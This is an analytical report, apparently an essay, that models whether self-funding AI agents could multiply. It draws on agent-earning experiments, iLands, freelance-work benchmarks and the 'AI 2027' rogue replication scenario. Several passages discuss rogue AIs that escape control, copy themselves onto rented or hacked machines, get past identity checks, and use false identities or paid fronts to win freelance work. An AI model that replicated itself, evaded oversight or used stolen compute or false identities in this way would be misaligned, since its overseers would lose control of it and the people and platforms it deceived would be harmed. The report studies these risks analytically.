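*I gave my AI agent $50* reports the strongest success. The owner told an agent called Earendel to earn enough to buy its own computer. In February 2026 it offered a free download and a paid one priced from $12, and 26 sales brought in $880.30 within seven days. The owner then ordered a Mac mini. Earendel's revenue was about $126 a day, more than six times the illustrative agent's running cost.

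Some buyers were probably supporting the experiment more than buying a download, which may be why Earendel did so well. The average buyer paid $34, almost three times the minimum price. Five buyers, who paid $50, $57.50, $77, $150 and $185, supplied 59% of the money. Earendel's website showed its revenue as it came in, and most of the larger payments arrived in the last two days before it reached its goal. The figures cover a single week, so they don't show whether anyone was still paying a month later.

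### Shops, a café and radio stations

Andon Labs, a research company, tests agents on longer business tasks. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* explains the company's main argument that brief tests miss failures that appear only after an agent has worked alone for weeks. In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, the better models of the time made a profit in most runs, but in some the agent forgot an order, misread a delivery date or got stuck repeating itself, and the business collapsed. In a population of agents, these collapses would add to the loss rate, so a good average profit would overstate how fast the population could grow.

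Andon Labs then worked with Anthropic on a real shop, made up of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money in its first phase, in 2025, and did better later with newer models. However, a shop's profit on its goods is higher than r − c because it leaves out the agent's model bill and any wages.

The company's later projects are more ambitious. The Rogue AI Agent Tracker (2026), a website that scores news about independent agents, lists a café where an agent hired the staff, and radio stations whose agents had bank accounts and looked for sponsors. In June 2026 the tracker's strongest evidence of agents covering their own costs was this search for sponsors, which it scored 4 out of 10. The tracker's makers gave it that score even though they predicted on the same page that there would be "self-sustaining" agents by about the middle of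 August.

Agents have so far done better in simulated businesses than in real ones. *CEO-BENCH* (2026), a test by Princeton researchers, gives each model $1 million to manage a simulated company. It reports that only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than they started with, and that a simple rule-based program beat all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol earned nothing in either of Bottleneck Labs' experiments. The simulation provides customers, while the real agents failed mostly at finding them.

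### iLands

The largest group of AI agents meant to support themselves is on iLands, a platform that opened to the public on 27 July 2026. A user creates an agent with a name, a personality and a goal, and the agent can then offer services to people and to other agents. Each agent has a balance of "tokens", the platform's own unit of account rather than pieces of text. When the balance reaches zero, the agent stops until somebody adds more.

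On 10 September, the journalist Ernie Smith (2026) shared a statement in which the founder, Kaixin Tang, equated 1,000 tokens with roughly $1 of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spends about 230 a day on average, or about $0.23, so an agent that earns nothing lasts between 13 and 43 days. Tang counted more than 27,000 agents, of which 173 had run out of tokens and stopped.

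At the $5 per million text tokens that SemiAnalysis reported for its own staff, $0.23 a day buys 46,000 tokens, less than one turn of the loop in the earlier example uses. The same money would buy more tokens from a cheaper model, but the average iLands agent is probably idle for most of the day.

Smith's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), published in Tedium, describes more than a dozen emails in three days from iLands agents that offered to do research for around $25. One sale at that price would cover the average agent's costs for more than a hundred days. But Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) notes that many of the agents wrote about how little they were making. One offered him a story about agents that were selling while "almost nobody's buying". The agents' services included checking an article for $20, describing street-view pictures and explaining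 what an AI agent is. The Russian article *Искусственный интеллект научился попрошайничать* (2026) recounts that another agent, Yun, wrote to the magazine Futurism that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform.

The best measure of the agents' earnings comes from a report that Nature published on 25 September. According to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, the founders count about 70,000 active agents, and Tang estimates that users still buy about 80% of the agents' tokens. Earnings can therefore pay for at most a fifth of the tokens, which is less than $0.05 per agent per day if Tang's figure for average spending still held. The true amount is probably lower, because part of that fifth may be payments from other agents or free tokens from the company, which told users that it was covering much of the computing cost itself.

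One agent did find customers. According to the Greek business site Newmoney, an agent called Pip emailed the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin on 9 September to ask for small paid jobs. Shevlin posted the email on X, where one reader gave Pip a $20 job and another paid $50 for a description of what it is like to be an AI agent. At the average rate of spending, $70 would keep Pip running for about ten months. But Pip got the work because a well-known philosopher publicised its email, and the same email would be spam if a thousand more agents sent it.

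The platform has still grown quickly. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) cites the company's figure of more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September, three times the number in Tang's statement. People created and paid for most of the new agents, so this growth doesn't show how fast agents could multiply on their own earnings. The small number of stopped agents doesn't show that the rest were earning, because many were only weeks old and users could add to their funds.

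### The measured figures in r − c

The next table converts the published figures to dollars per agent per day. For the seven-agent race, it uses the first week, when each agent spent $10 on top of its subscription.

| Attempt | Period | Revenue (r) | Running cost (c) | r − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with an existing app | 1 day | $0 | about $447 | −$447 |
| Seven models with $300 each | 3 days | $0 | about $150 | −$150 |
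| Seven coding agents with $100 each | 7 days | $0 | about $2 | −$2 |
| OpenClaw agent with a human partner | 30 days | $1.57 | $13.70 | −$12.13 |
| Atlas | 6 weeks | $1.17 | $1.50 to $4.07 | −$0.33 to −$2.90 |
| Average iLands agent | September 2026 | under $0.05 | $0.23 | about −$0.18 or lower |
| Earendel | 7 days | $126 | not published | unknown |

The agents in the table cost between $0.23 and $447 a day. Those that spent the most earned nothing, and the two that made one sale each were among the cheaper ones. Atlas came closest to breaking even, but its revenue was a single $49 payment and its cost figure includes only model use.

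When r is less than c, agents can't fund new ones, and the growth rate is the negative of the loss rate. An agent that loses money steadily runs out after a time equal to its reserve divided by c − r. With a reserve of $300, the agent in *30 days building with Clawdbot* would last about 25 days, and one of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents would last two days. An iLands agent that earned the maximum of $0.05 a day would last between 16 and 54 days on its opening balance.

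Earendel's revenue gives the opposite result. If it cost $20 a day to run and each copy cost $300 to set up, a population of agents like it would grow by 35% a day, double every two days and reach about 39,000 within a month. The formula assumes that every copy earns as much as the first. But Earendel sold the story of an agent saving up for its first computer, and few people would pay to hear it a second time. One good week from a publicised agent therefore can't be used to estimate r.

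### Who publishes these results

Many of the agents sell products about themselves. Running Unattended sells a $39 guide to running an agent the same way, and the person who paid Pip $50 wanted an account of being an agent. Publicity raises revenue for these first few agents, but that advantage disappears as the number of agents grows. Tests on ordinary freelance jobs, which the next sections cover, avoid this problem.

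The people who publish the results have a stake in them. iLands sells tokens to its users, and the owner of a small agent business gains customers from a post about its struggles. Bottleneck Labs gains readers from a dramatic failure, but it also released complete records of what its seven agents did, so anyone can check its claims more thoroughly than those in most of the other accounts.

Dramatic failures and surprising successes get attention, so the cases most likely to be missing from the public record are dull, profitable ones. If an agent earned $30 a day cleaning up spreadsheets, its owner would have good reasons to keep it secret, since publicity would bring competitors and might prompt a freelance site to close the account. To outsiders, the agent would look like an ordinary freelancer. The public record therefore can't rule out that some agents pay their own way. It does show that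 this is hard for an agent with a leading model, a computer and a few hundred dollars, because several people tried it and would have had good reason to announce a success.

Most of these attempts used models from the first eight months of 2026, and newer models might do better. In a useful test, the agent would pay its full model bill from its own account, run for several months, and sell to customers who didn't know about the experiment.

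### Have any agents paid for copies of themselves?

The helpers that some of these agents used don't count as funded copies, because they drew on their owner's money and had no budgets of their own. Operation Talon's agent designed five specialised agents, and Mark ran up to eleven at once. Agents can also copy themselves without paying. The Rogue AI Agent Tracker lists a contained test in which University of Toronto researchers and others had an AI program spread across a network of 33 machines. The program had no costs to cover because it ran its own reasoning on graphics processors it had broken into.

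Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program that its creator, Sigil Wen, announced on 17 February 2026, comes closest in design to a self-funding population. Wen claimed to have built the first AI that earns its own existence and replicates without a human. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, an automaton starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, pays all its costs from it and stops when the wallet is empty.

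Conway Research divides an automaton's life into four stages according to its balance. An automaton with enough money uses a leading model. When the balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops tasks that can wait. At the next stage it does the minimum and looks for any source of income, and at zero it stops. Its running cost therefore falls as its money runs out. If an automaton with $300 and no income spends $20 a day until it has $100 left, and $10 a day after that, it lasts 20 days, compared with 15 at a constant $20. The extra time helps only if the automaton can still win customers with the cheaper model.

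A successful automaton copies itself by renting a new server, putting money in a new wallet, writing the copy's instructions and starting the copy. Parent and copy then keep separate wallets, so a population of automatons would grow more slowly than if they pooled their surplus.

Automatons run on Conway Cloud, a service that Conway Research operates, and use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to this dependence, among other things. He argued that an agent can't be sovereign while it relies on models that large, centralised companies run. On Qu and colleagues' scale, an automaton that earned enough to cover its costs would be at Level 2, because whoever runs its only host could still stop it.

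Conway Research's documentation explains how an automaton copies itself but doesn't give the number of automatons that have started, made a profit, paid for a copy or stopped. Press reports repeat the claim that the program can do these things, also without revenue figures. Outsiders should be able to do part of this count, since each automaton registers its identity on a public blockchain and receives its money in a wallet that anyone can look up. It is harder to work out where the money came from, because Conway Research also supplies a command that lets an automaton's creator add funds. A healthy balance may therefore come from customers or from the creator.

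## What sets the largest population a market can support?

The growth formula, g = s(r − c)/K − μ, holds only until the agents start competing for the same customers. Revenue per agent (r) then falls, and growth slows until the population reaches its carrying capacity.

### Logistic growth

Ecologists usually describe a population with a ceiling by the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published in 1838:

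dN/dt = gN(1 − N/N*)

N is the number of agents, g is the daily growth rate in an empty market, and N* is the carrying capacity. (Textbooks write the carrying capacity as K, which here stands for the start-up cost.) The part in brackets is the share of the carrying capacity that is still unused. If the carrying capacity is 1,000 agents and g is 1.67% a day, a population of 100 grows by 1.5% a day, one of 500 by 0.83%, and one of 900 by 0.17%. The population therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time. Growing from 100 agents to 900 takes 264 days, twice as long as it would at a steady 1.67%.

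In the logistic model of an agent population, each new agent lowers every agent's revenue by the same small amount. If the illustrative agents never stop and their ceiling is 1,000, each agent's revenue falls from $25 a day in an empty market to $20 in a full one, or half a cent a day for each agent added.

### The ceiling in money

The logistic equation doesn't explain where the ceiling comes from. For agents that live on a market's money, it follows from their accounts. If N agents share capturable revenue of M dollars a day equally, each earns M/N, and the growth rate is

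g = s(M/N − c)/K − μ

Growth stops when this equals zero. If the agents reinvest their whole surplus (s = 1), that happens when

M/N = c + μK, so N* = M/(c + μK)

The term μK is each agent's daily share of the cost of replacing lost agents. If 1% of agents stop each day and a new one costs $300, μK is $3. If an agent also costs $20 a day to run, it has to earn $23 a day in a full market.

Suppose customers will pay agents $100 million a year, or about $274,000 a day. The next table gives the ceiling at different loss rates.

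| Agents that stop each day | Revenue each agent needs | Carrying capacity |
|---|---|---|
| none | $20.00 | 13,700 |
| 0.5% | $21.50 | 12,700 |
| 1% | $23.00 | 11,900 |
| 1.5% | $24.50 | 11,200 |
| 2% | $26.00 | none |

The last row has no ceiling because an illustrative agent earns at most $25 a day, however much money the market holds. Any population of these agents that can grow has a ceiling between about 11,000 and 13,700, because each agent needs at least $20 a day and can earn no more than $25. When margins are thin, M/c is therefore a good estimate of the ceiling, and it is harder to determine whether the population can grow at all.

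A developer who takes part of the surplus also lowers the maximum population, because the replacement term becomes μK/s, where s is the share of the surplus the agents keep. Taking half the surplus lowers the maximum as much as doubling the loss rate would.

The formula assumes that an agent costs $20 a day whether or not it has work, which fits agents that rent a whole machine but not agents that pay by the token. Suppose an agent that pays by the token spends 80 cents for each dollar it earns and nothing while it waits. Its surplus is 20% of its revenue, so growth stops when revenue falls to $15 a day, where the surplus just covers the $3 needed for replacements. The same $100 million then supports about 18,300 agents, each working 60% of the time.

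How the market fills affects how soon growth slows, but not the population's ceiling. If each agent keeps earning $25 until the whole $100 million is taken, a population without losses grows at full speed to about 11,000 agents, then levels off within weeks. It gets from one agent to 90% of its ceiling in about 568 days. With logistic growth, where earnings fall from the beginning, this takes about 703 days. Logistic growth is probably more realistic, because the first agents would take the easiest and best-paid jobs.

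### What a larger market changes

If M is ten times as large, the ceiling without losses rises tenfold, from 13,700 agents to 137,000. But growing tenfold takes only about 3.3 doublings, because 2^3.3 is about 10. At 42 days a doubling, the population needs about 138 more days to reach the higher ceiling. A logistic population that starts from one agent is halfway to its ceiling after 571 days in the smaller market and after 710 days in the larger one.

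A large error in the estimated size of a market therefore changes the final population a lot, but changes the date it is reached only modestly. An error in the growth rate mostly changes the date. If 1% of agents stop each day, the ceiling falls by only 13%, but one agent's descendants need almost four years to reach half of it. Models, prices and platform rules would change so much in that time that the calculation would probably no longer apply.

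### When cheaper work brings new customers

M can also change with the agents' prices. Agents that compete for customers will cut prices, and cheaper work attracts buyers who would not have paid the old price. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) argues that low costs could make very small jobs, such as writing a single program, worth buying, and that clients could subcontract even minor tasks. It concludes that cheaper agents need not reduce total spending on labour.

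Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 1.5 means that a 1% price cut raises the amount of work customers buy by about 1.5%. The effect compounds over larger cuts, so halving the price multiplies the amount they buy by 2^1.5, or about 2.83, and raises their total spending by about 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 1.41 times as much at half the price, and spending falls by 29%. With an elasticity of exactly 1, spending stays the same.

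Agents can't halve their prices and survive unless their cost per job also halves. That can happen if computing gets cheaper or if each agent does twice as much work for the same $20, and the two affect the population differently. The next table starts from the ceiling of 11,900 agents, with losses of 1% a day. Where computing costs halve, start-up costs halve too.

| Why the price halved | Ceiling, elasticity 1.5 | Ceiling, elasticity 0.5 |
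|---|---|---|
| Each agent costs half as much | 33,700 | 16,800 |
| Each agent does twice as much work | 16,800 | 8,400 |

If each agent does twice as much work and customers don't want much more of it, the market needs fewer agents. Making agents more capable can therefore shrink their population. This is most likely for jobs that a customer needs only once, such as moving an old website to a new host. Demand for small jobs that nobody buys today could grow far more than demand for these.

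Cheaper computing also reduces only part of an agent's costs. Of the five costs that Qu and colleagues list, tools and transaction fees may not fall when model prices do. If model use accounts for half of the $20 running cost and its price halves, the running cost falls to $15. If prices for work stay the same, the market can then support about 15,200 agents, up from 11,900.

### Computing as a second limit

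A population with revenue of $100 million a year is too small to use up the world's AI chips. If four agents share one H100, 11,900 agents need about 3,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025, so the agents would use at most one in every 4,000. Even if they spent all their revenue on computing, their spending would equal 0.2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said his company would spend on computing in 2026.

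At this size the agents have almost no effect on computing prices, but other buyers' demand can raise the agents' costs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing about 3.4 times a year, while demand at current prices appears to be growing about tenfold. If both continued for a year, buyers would want almost three times as many tokens as the chips could supply, and prices would rise until demand fell to match supply. If the price elasticity of demand were 1.5, the price would have to double.

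Epoch AI calls its demand figures highly uncertain and expects efficiency gains to let small, cheap models quickly match today's best. An agent that could switch to such a model might avoid much of the increase, but its customers could switch too and would then have less reason to pay the agent.

Asianet Newsable reported that rents had risen since January 2026 by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. The Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) suggests that more efficient models may be part of the reason. If each chip can do more useful work, more uses become worth paying for, and total demand for chips can rise. Economists call this the Jevons effect, and it requires an elasticity above 1. Higher rents alone don't prove that the Jevons effect occurred, because demand would also have risen if AI companies had more money to spend.

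Small buyers may face the steepest increases. According to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, Nvidia listed its RTX PRO 6000 card at $16,000 in August, up from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025. Large companies can lock in supplies with long contracts, while small firms have less bargaining power and a self-funding agent with $300 would have even less.

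The rise may not last. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in the preceding weeks. EconoTimes reported mixed price changes that month, with the B200 up 4.7% in a week to $9.52 an hour and the B300 down 5.7%.

A 10% rise in running cost, from $20 to $22, stops the illustrative population from growing at any size. The ceiling is a poor warning of this because it falls only slightly beforehand, from 11,900 at $20 to 11,400 at $21 and about 11,000 just below $22.

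The agents' own demand for chips becomes important in much larger markets. At four agents to a card, it would take 480,000 to 640,000 agents to use 1% of the chips that Epoch AI counts, and $4 billion to $5.4 billion a year to support them at $23 a day each. If each doubling of the population beyond this size raised running costs by 10%, the population of illustrative agents would stop growing after one more doubling, because they couldn't afford a larger increase. Agents with much wider margins could keep multiplying, but each would need more revenue as costs rose, so a market ten times larger would support only about 7.6 times as many.

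### Which agents survive in a full market

So far all the agents have been identical. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), which models populations of cooperating AI systems, allows for different models, tools and budgets but holds the mix fixed as the population grows. In a full market the mix would change, because some agents can survive on less income than others.

A lineage is an agent and all its copies. Suppose the market is full of illustrative agents, each earning the $23 a day it needs. Someone then starts a lineage whose agents each cost $18 a day to run, with the same start-up cost and loss rate. These agents need only $21 a day, so they multiply and take customers, and revenue per agent falls below $23. The older agents can no longer pay to replace all those that stop, so their numbers shrink. The new lineage grows until revenue per agent falls to $21. It can maintain its numbers at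 that level, and the older lineage dies out.

The cheaper lineage wins without price cuts or sabotage, because its growth lowers everyone's revenue to a level that only it can survive. Biologists call this competitive exclusion. The market now supports about 13,000 agents instead of 11,900, none of them from the original lineage.

The replacement may take years. A $2 difference in daily running cost, divided by the $300 start-up cost, lets the cheaper lineage grow 0.67% a day faster. At that rate it needs about 3.8 years to go from 1% of the population to 99%. A lineage that costs $10 a day to run spreads much faster, and makes up a third of the population after about four months, when revenue per agent drops to $20 and the older agents stop making a profit.

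An agent needs c + μK/s a day, so a low running cost is only one way to need less. An agent that costs $21 a day but whose lineage loses only 0.2% of its members each day needs $21.60, so it would displace the $20 agent that needs $23. Agents that attract fewer bans could therefore replace cheaper ones that break the rules openly.

A lineage also needs less money if it reinvests more of its surplus. At a loss rate of 0.5%, a lineage that pays half its surplus to its developer needs $23 a day, while one that keeps it all needs $21.50. Over time, competition would favour lineages that pay their developers less, whether or not anyone intended it.

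If agents differ in skill, their ability to compete depends on their cost per job. An agent that costs twice as much to run but finishes three times as many paid jobs can charge less for each one and still survive. A better model can therefore displace a cheaper one if customers have enough work for it.

Reputation could reverse these results. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* points out that one successful agent can work for many clients at once, which no human freelancer can do. An agent with a strong reputation might win most of the jobs in a market, even against cheaper rivals, and keep its prices well above its costs. If it paid for all its work from one wallet, it would count as a single agent with very high costs, and the market's carrying capacity could be close to one agent.

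### The AI 2027 rogue replication scenario

The most detailed public forecast of a large agent population is a fictional scenario with numerical estimates. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes a race to automate AI research, led by an invented company called OpenBrain. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is a variant that adds "rogue AIs", which escape human control and copy themselves across rented computers.

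In this variant, a developer releases a sufficiently capable model for anyone to download in mid-2026. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately set it loose with some starting cryptocurrency and instructions to earn more. The population reaches about 100,000 in November 2026, about 1 million in early 2027 and 1.7 million in mid-2027. About 70% of the rogue AIs of November 2026 exist to earn money, 20% carry out government-funded cyberwarfare, and the rest have other goals, some of them destructive. Most of the money-earning AIs send part of their income to the people who deployed them, and many break the law.

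The figures for 2026 depend on how many rogue AIs people start. If the first wave has about 150 days to reach 100,000 agents, a population starting from one agent would have to double every nine days. If the population doubled every 42 days, as the illustrative agents do without losses, people would have to start about 8,200 agents, at a total cost of $2.5 million. With losses of 1% a day, they would have to start about 36,800, at a total cost of $11 million. A few wealthy sponsors or a few thousand enthusiasts could afford either sum, but much of the early population would then exist because people had paid for it.

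The next stage is close to the illustrative case, since growing from 100,000 to 1 million between mid-November and mid-April requires a doubling every 45 days. Growth then slows, and a logistic curve through Ånestrand's three figures levels off between 2.0 and 2.6 million, depending on whether "mid-2027" means June or July. This agrees with Ånestrand's reply to a reader that the population could reach a few million instances at most, because each one needs so much computing. In the scenario, "saturation" means the point where such bottlenecks make further growth difficult.

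The amount of money these populations need is harder to reconcile with what agents have earned so far. In the original scenario, most rogue AIs run Agent-2, a stolen OpenBrain model, by early 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, gives enough detail to estimate what that would cost. Dean expects a leading model of early 2027 to have about 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. In a compressed format they would fill 5 terabytes of memory. Dean puts an H100's memory at 90 gigabytes, so storing one copy would take 56 cards. At the October rent of $2.74 an hour per card that EconoTimes reported, those cards would cost almost $3,700 a day even if the model did no work.

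Sharing hardware lowers the cost per agent. Dean calculates that a future chip with about the memory and speed of 200 H100s could serve 440 copies of such a model at once, each working with 20,000 tokens on average. Two hundred H100s would cost about $13,200 a day, or $30 per copy. If each copy worked with 50,000 tokens, as in the earlier example of an agent's loop, the cards could serve only about 176 copies, at $75 a day each. Both costs are based on cards that are never idle.

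| Date in the scenario | Rogue AIs | Yearly cost at $23 a day each | At $30 | At $75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 100,000 | $0.8 billion | before Agent-2 | before Agent-2 |
| Early 2027 | 1 million | $8.4 billion | $11 billion | $27 billion |
| Mid-2027 | 1.7 million | $14 billion | $19 billion | $47 billion |

The $30 and $75 figures cover only card rental, so the totals would be higher. Government funding for some of the cyberwarfare agents would reduce the revenue needed, but the money that earning agents send to their deployers would increase it. For most of the population to fund itself, it would have to capture many billions of dollars a year from the legal and illegal markets it could enter.

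The supply of chips would be less of a problem. Dean forecast a world stock equal to 18 million H100s at the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that Epoch AI later estimated chipmakers had sold, and 40 million at the end of 2026. A million copies of Agent-2 would need between 1% and 3% of that. But they would be bidding against companies with far more money, and their bill of $11 billion to $27 billion would make them one of the largest customers, so their demand would raise rents. Rents would probably limit the population long before the number of chips did.

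The scenario's agents also replace one another faster than reinvested profits would allow. Most of the rogue population switches to Agent-2 soon after the model leaks. To grow from 1% to 90% of the population within a month, a new lineage would need a growth advantage of about 23% a day. At a start-up cost of $300, it would have to earn a daily surplus $68 larger than its rivals'. More plausibly, existing agents would change models and keep their wallets, accounts and customers.

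In Ånestrand's scenario, governments shut down the most harmful rogue AIs first and make cloud companies check their customers' identities. In the formula, the shutdowns raise the loss rate for conspicuous agents, and the identity checks raise the cost of starting any agent. Agents that earn money without attracting attention would then have the advantage, which fits their 70% share of the population.

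Stolen computing would weaken the money limit. Some of the scenario's agents get past the identity checks by hacking, and an agent on a machine it has broken into pays no rent, so its running cost could be close to zero. The number of such agents would depend on how many poorly protected machines they could find and how quickly the owners noticed. A model that needs 56 H100s would find few machines where it could run unnoticed.

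The scenario's date for 100,000 rogue AIs has passed. The closest published number is the 81,000 active agents on iLands, a mostly subsidised population on one company's platform.

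## How much could agents earn from online work and services?

The last section supposed that customers would pay agents $100 million a year. A better estimate of capturable revenue needs three numbers:

M = market size × share of the work agents can do × share of that money they would win

The last factor is measured in today's prices, so an agent that charges $300 for a job that now pays $600 earns half of the money. Only lawful work counts here, because income from scams works differently.

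### What clients spend on freelance work

Upwork is a website where businesses hire freelancers for work done on a computer. For the third quarter of 2026, Upwork (2026) reported client spending, which it calls gross services volume, of $914 million and revenue of $186 million. Freelancers received roughly the difference, $728 million. This estimate is approximate because Upwork's revenue includes services to large companies as well as fees on freelancers' pay. At that rate, clients spend about $3.7 billion a year and freelancers receive about $2.9 billion, and an agent would have to cover its costs from its share of the $2.9 billion.

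The market has been shrinking. Clients spent $986 million on Upwork in the first quarter of 2026 and $966 million in the second, according to its August results (Upwork, 2026). Second-quarter spending was 3.6% lower than a year earlier, and the number of active clients had fallen by 4% to 763,000. The remaining clients spend more each, and the company is shifting towards larger customers and more complex projects.

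Upwork has rivals, such as Fiverr, and many freelancers find clients without any platform. Agents could also sell apps, articles or data. The estimates at the end of this section therefore start with the measured figure for Upwork and add an assumed amount for the rest of the market. That amount is zero in the low case, equal to the Upwork figure in the middle case, and nine times the Upwork figure in the high case.

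Payments between agents add little to the total. Visa's figures for x402 come to about $16 million a year, less than half of 1% of what clients spend on Upwork. Payments between self-funding agents cancel out, so only payments from agents spending a person's money add to M.

### The Remote Labor Index

The best evidence on what agents can do comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from real freelance jobs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes how the researchers collected 550 finished projects from 358 Upwork freelancers and kept the 240 that were complete and good enough to use. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, the price and the hours the work took. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, logos, sound effects, data analysis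 and web apps.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three trained evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average was about 29 hours and $600, because a few projects were very large.

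*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the first reports had put at 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, and the score would still have been 14.6% if the model had failed the other 22.

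Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, reports a much higher score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the latest leaderboard, dated 10 November. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. The Center for AI Safety says that the best score doubles about every three months, which fits the four doublings since October 2025. The score can double only once more, because the maximum is 100%.

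Some of the increase comes from the testers giving agents more resources. In 2025 each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and each project could take up to 24 hours. The testers had also added a second agent that criticises the work until the first one fixes it. The extra resources were reasonable for measuring what the models could do on a real commission, but a self-funding agent would have to pay for them.

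The test also leaves out much of the freelance market. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes physical work, jobs that need months to evaluate, and any job that involves dealing directly with the client. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that its tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. An agent doesn't need to take over a profession to cover its costs, but it does need to find out what a client wants, and the test's briefs already supply that information. Epoch AI's review of the test, *Remote Labor Index*, gives "Not enough info" in place of a verdict.

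Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work gave less encouraging results. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A 65% score doesn't translate into 65% of the pay, because a client may pay nothing for an incomplete floor plan.

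### What an accepted project costs

Dividing the spending limit by the pass rate gives the most that each accepted project could have cost, including failed attempts.

| Model | Score | Spending limit per project | Highest cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 |
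| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 | $949 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $150 (assumed) | $363 |

Real costs would be lower, because the testers set the limits so that most projects finished without reaching them. Fable 5.2's limit is an assumption based on Fable 5's. On these figures, Fable 5.2 is the first model whose cost per accepted project is clearly below the average price of $600, though it is still well above the median price of $200. If Upwork keeps a fifth of what the client pays, an agent running Fable 5.2 at the full limit breaks even on projects priced at about $456 and loses money on most projects in the test.

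This is the first real support for the illustrative agent's $25 a day. An agent that spends $20 a day could afford one $150 attempt every seven and a half days. On an average project, it would have a 41.3% chance of earning $600, less Upwork's share, which is worth about $197 per attempt, or $26 a day. With Fable 5's score in July, it would have earned about $10 a day. With Fable 5.2 and median projects, it would earn about $9 a day.

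The $26 is a long-run average, and payments would come about 18 days apart. A start-up cost of $300 pays for only two attempts, and both would fail 34% of the time. About a third of new agents would therefore go bankrupt before their first payment, even though the work is profitable on average and clients are always available.

Larger projects would suit these agents best. An earlier calculation assumed that an agent's chance of success falls as a job gets longer, which is a reasonable model for programming. But when the Center for AI Safety checked the July results, success rates were flat or slightly higher on jobs that had taken a person longer, because the kind of work mattered more than its length. The models couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and took only minutes to finish some that take a person hours. If that holds for Fable 5.2,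 an agent has about the same chance on a $2,000 project as on a $200 one, and should bid for the larger one.

Agents could also earn more by specialising. Scale Labs found that early successes clustered in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. An agent that accepted only such work might pass far more than 41% of its jobs, but it would compete for a smaller pool of money with every other agent that specialised in the same way.

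It is harder for an agent to tell which of its finished work is good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, adjusted it to match human evaluators on older models, and then tried it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25% and 8.33%. If the agents had delivered only the work this judge approved, clients would have rejected about two-thirds of GPT-5.5's deliveries and more than half of Opus 4.8's, even if the judge had caught every good project. In one case, GPT-5.5 made its picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of from the 3D model the client wanted, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice. A few deliveries like that would ruin a new freelancer's ratings.

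### Would clients hire an agent?

Passing the test means that a client would accept the work after seeing it. In a real market, the client first has to choose the agent from many applicants, usually based on its profile and earlier reviews. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' experiments failed at this stage. Getting chosen depends on the platform's rules as well as the client.

Upwork has opened its marketplace to AI, but people stay in charge of the accounts. In August it launched a server based on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI tools to other services. Clients can use it to have an agent draft a job post or search for freelancers, and freelancers can use it to send proposals and finished work from inside an AI tool. Upwork describes these as agents that clients and freelancers direct, so an agent with no person behind it doesn't fit either role.

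An agent could work through the account of a person who agreed to front for it, but that person would want to be paid. If they took 20% of the illustrative agent's $25 a day, the remaining $20 would just cover its running cost. An agent that used a false identity would keep the full $25 until the platform found out and closed the account, so it would have a higher loss rate instead.

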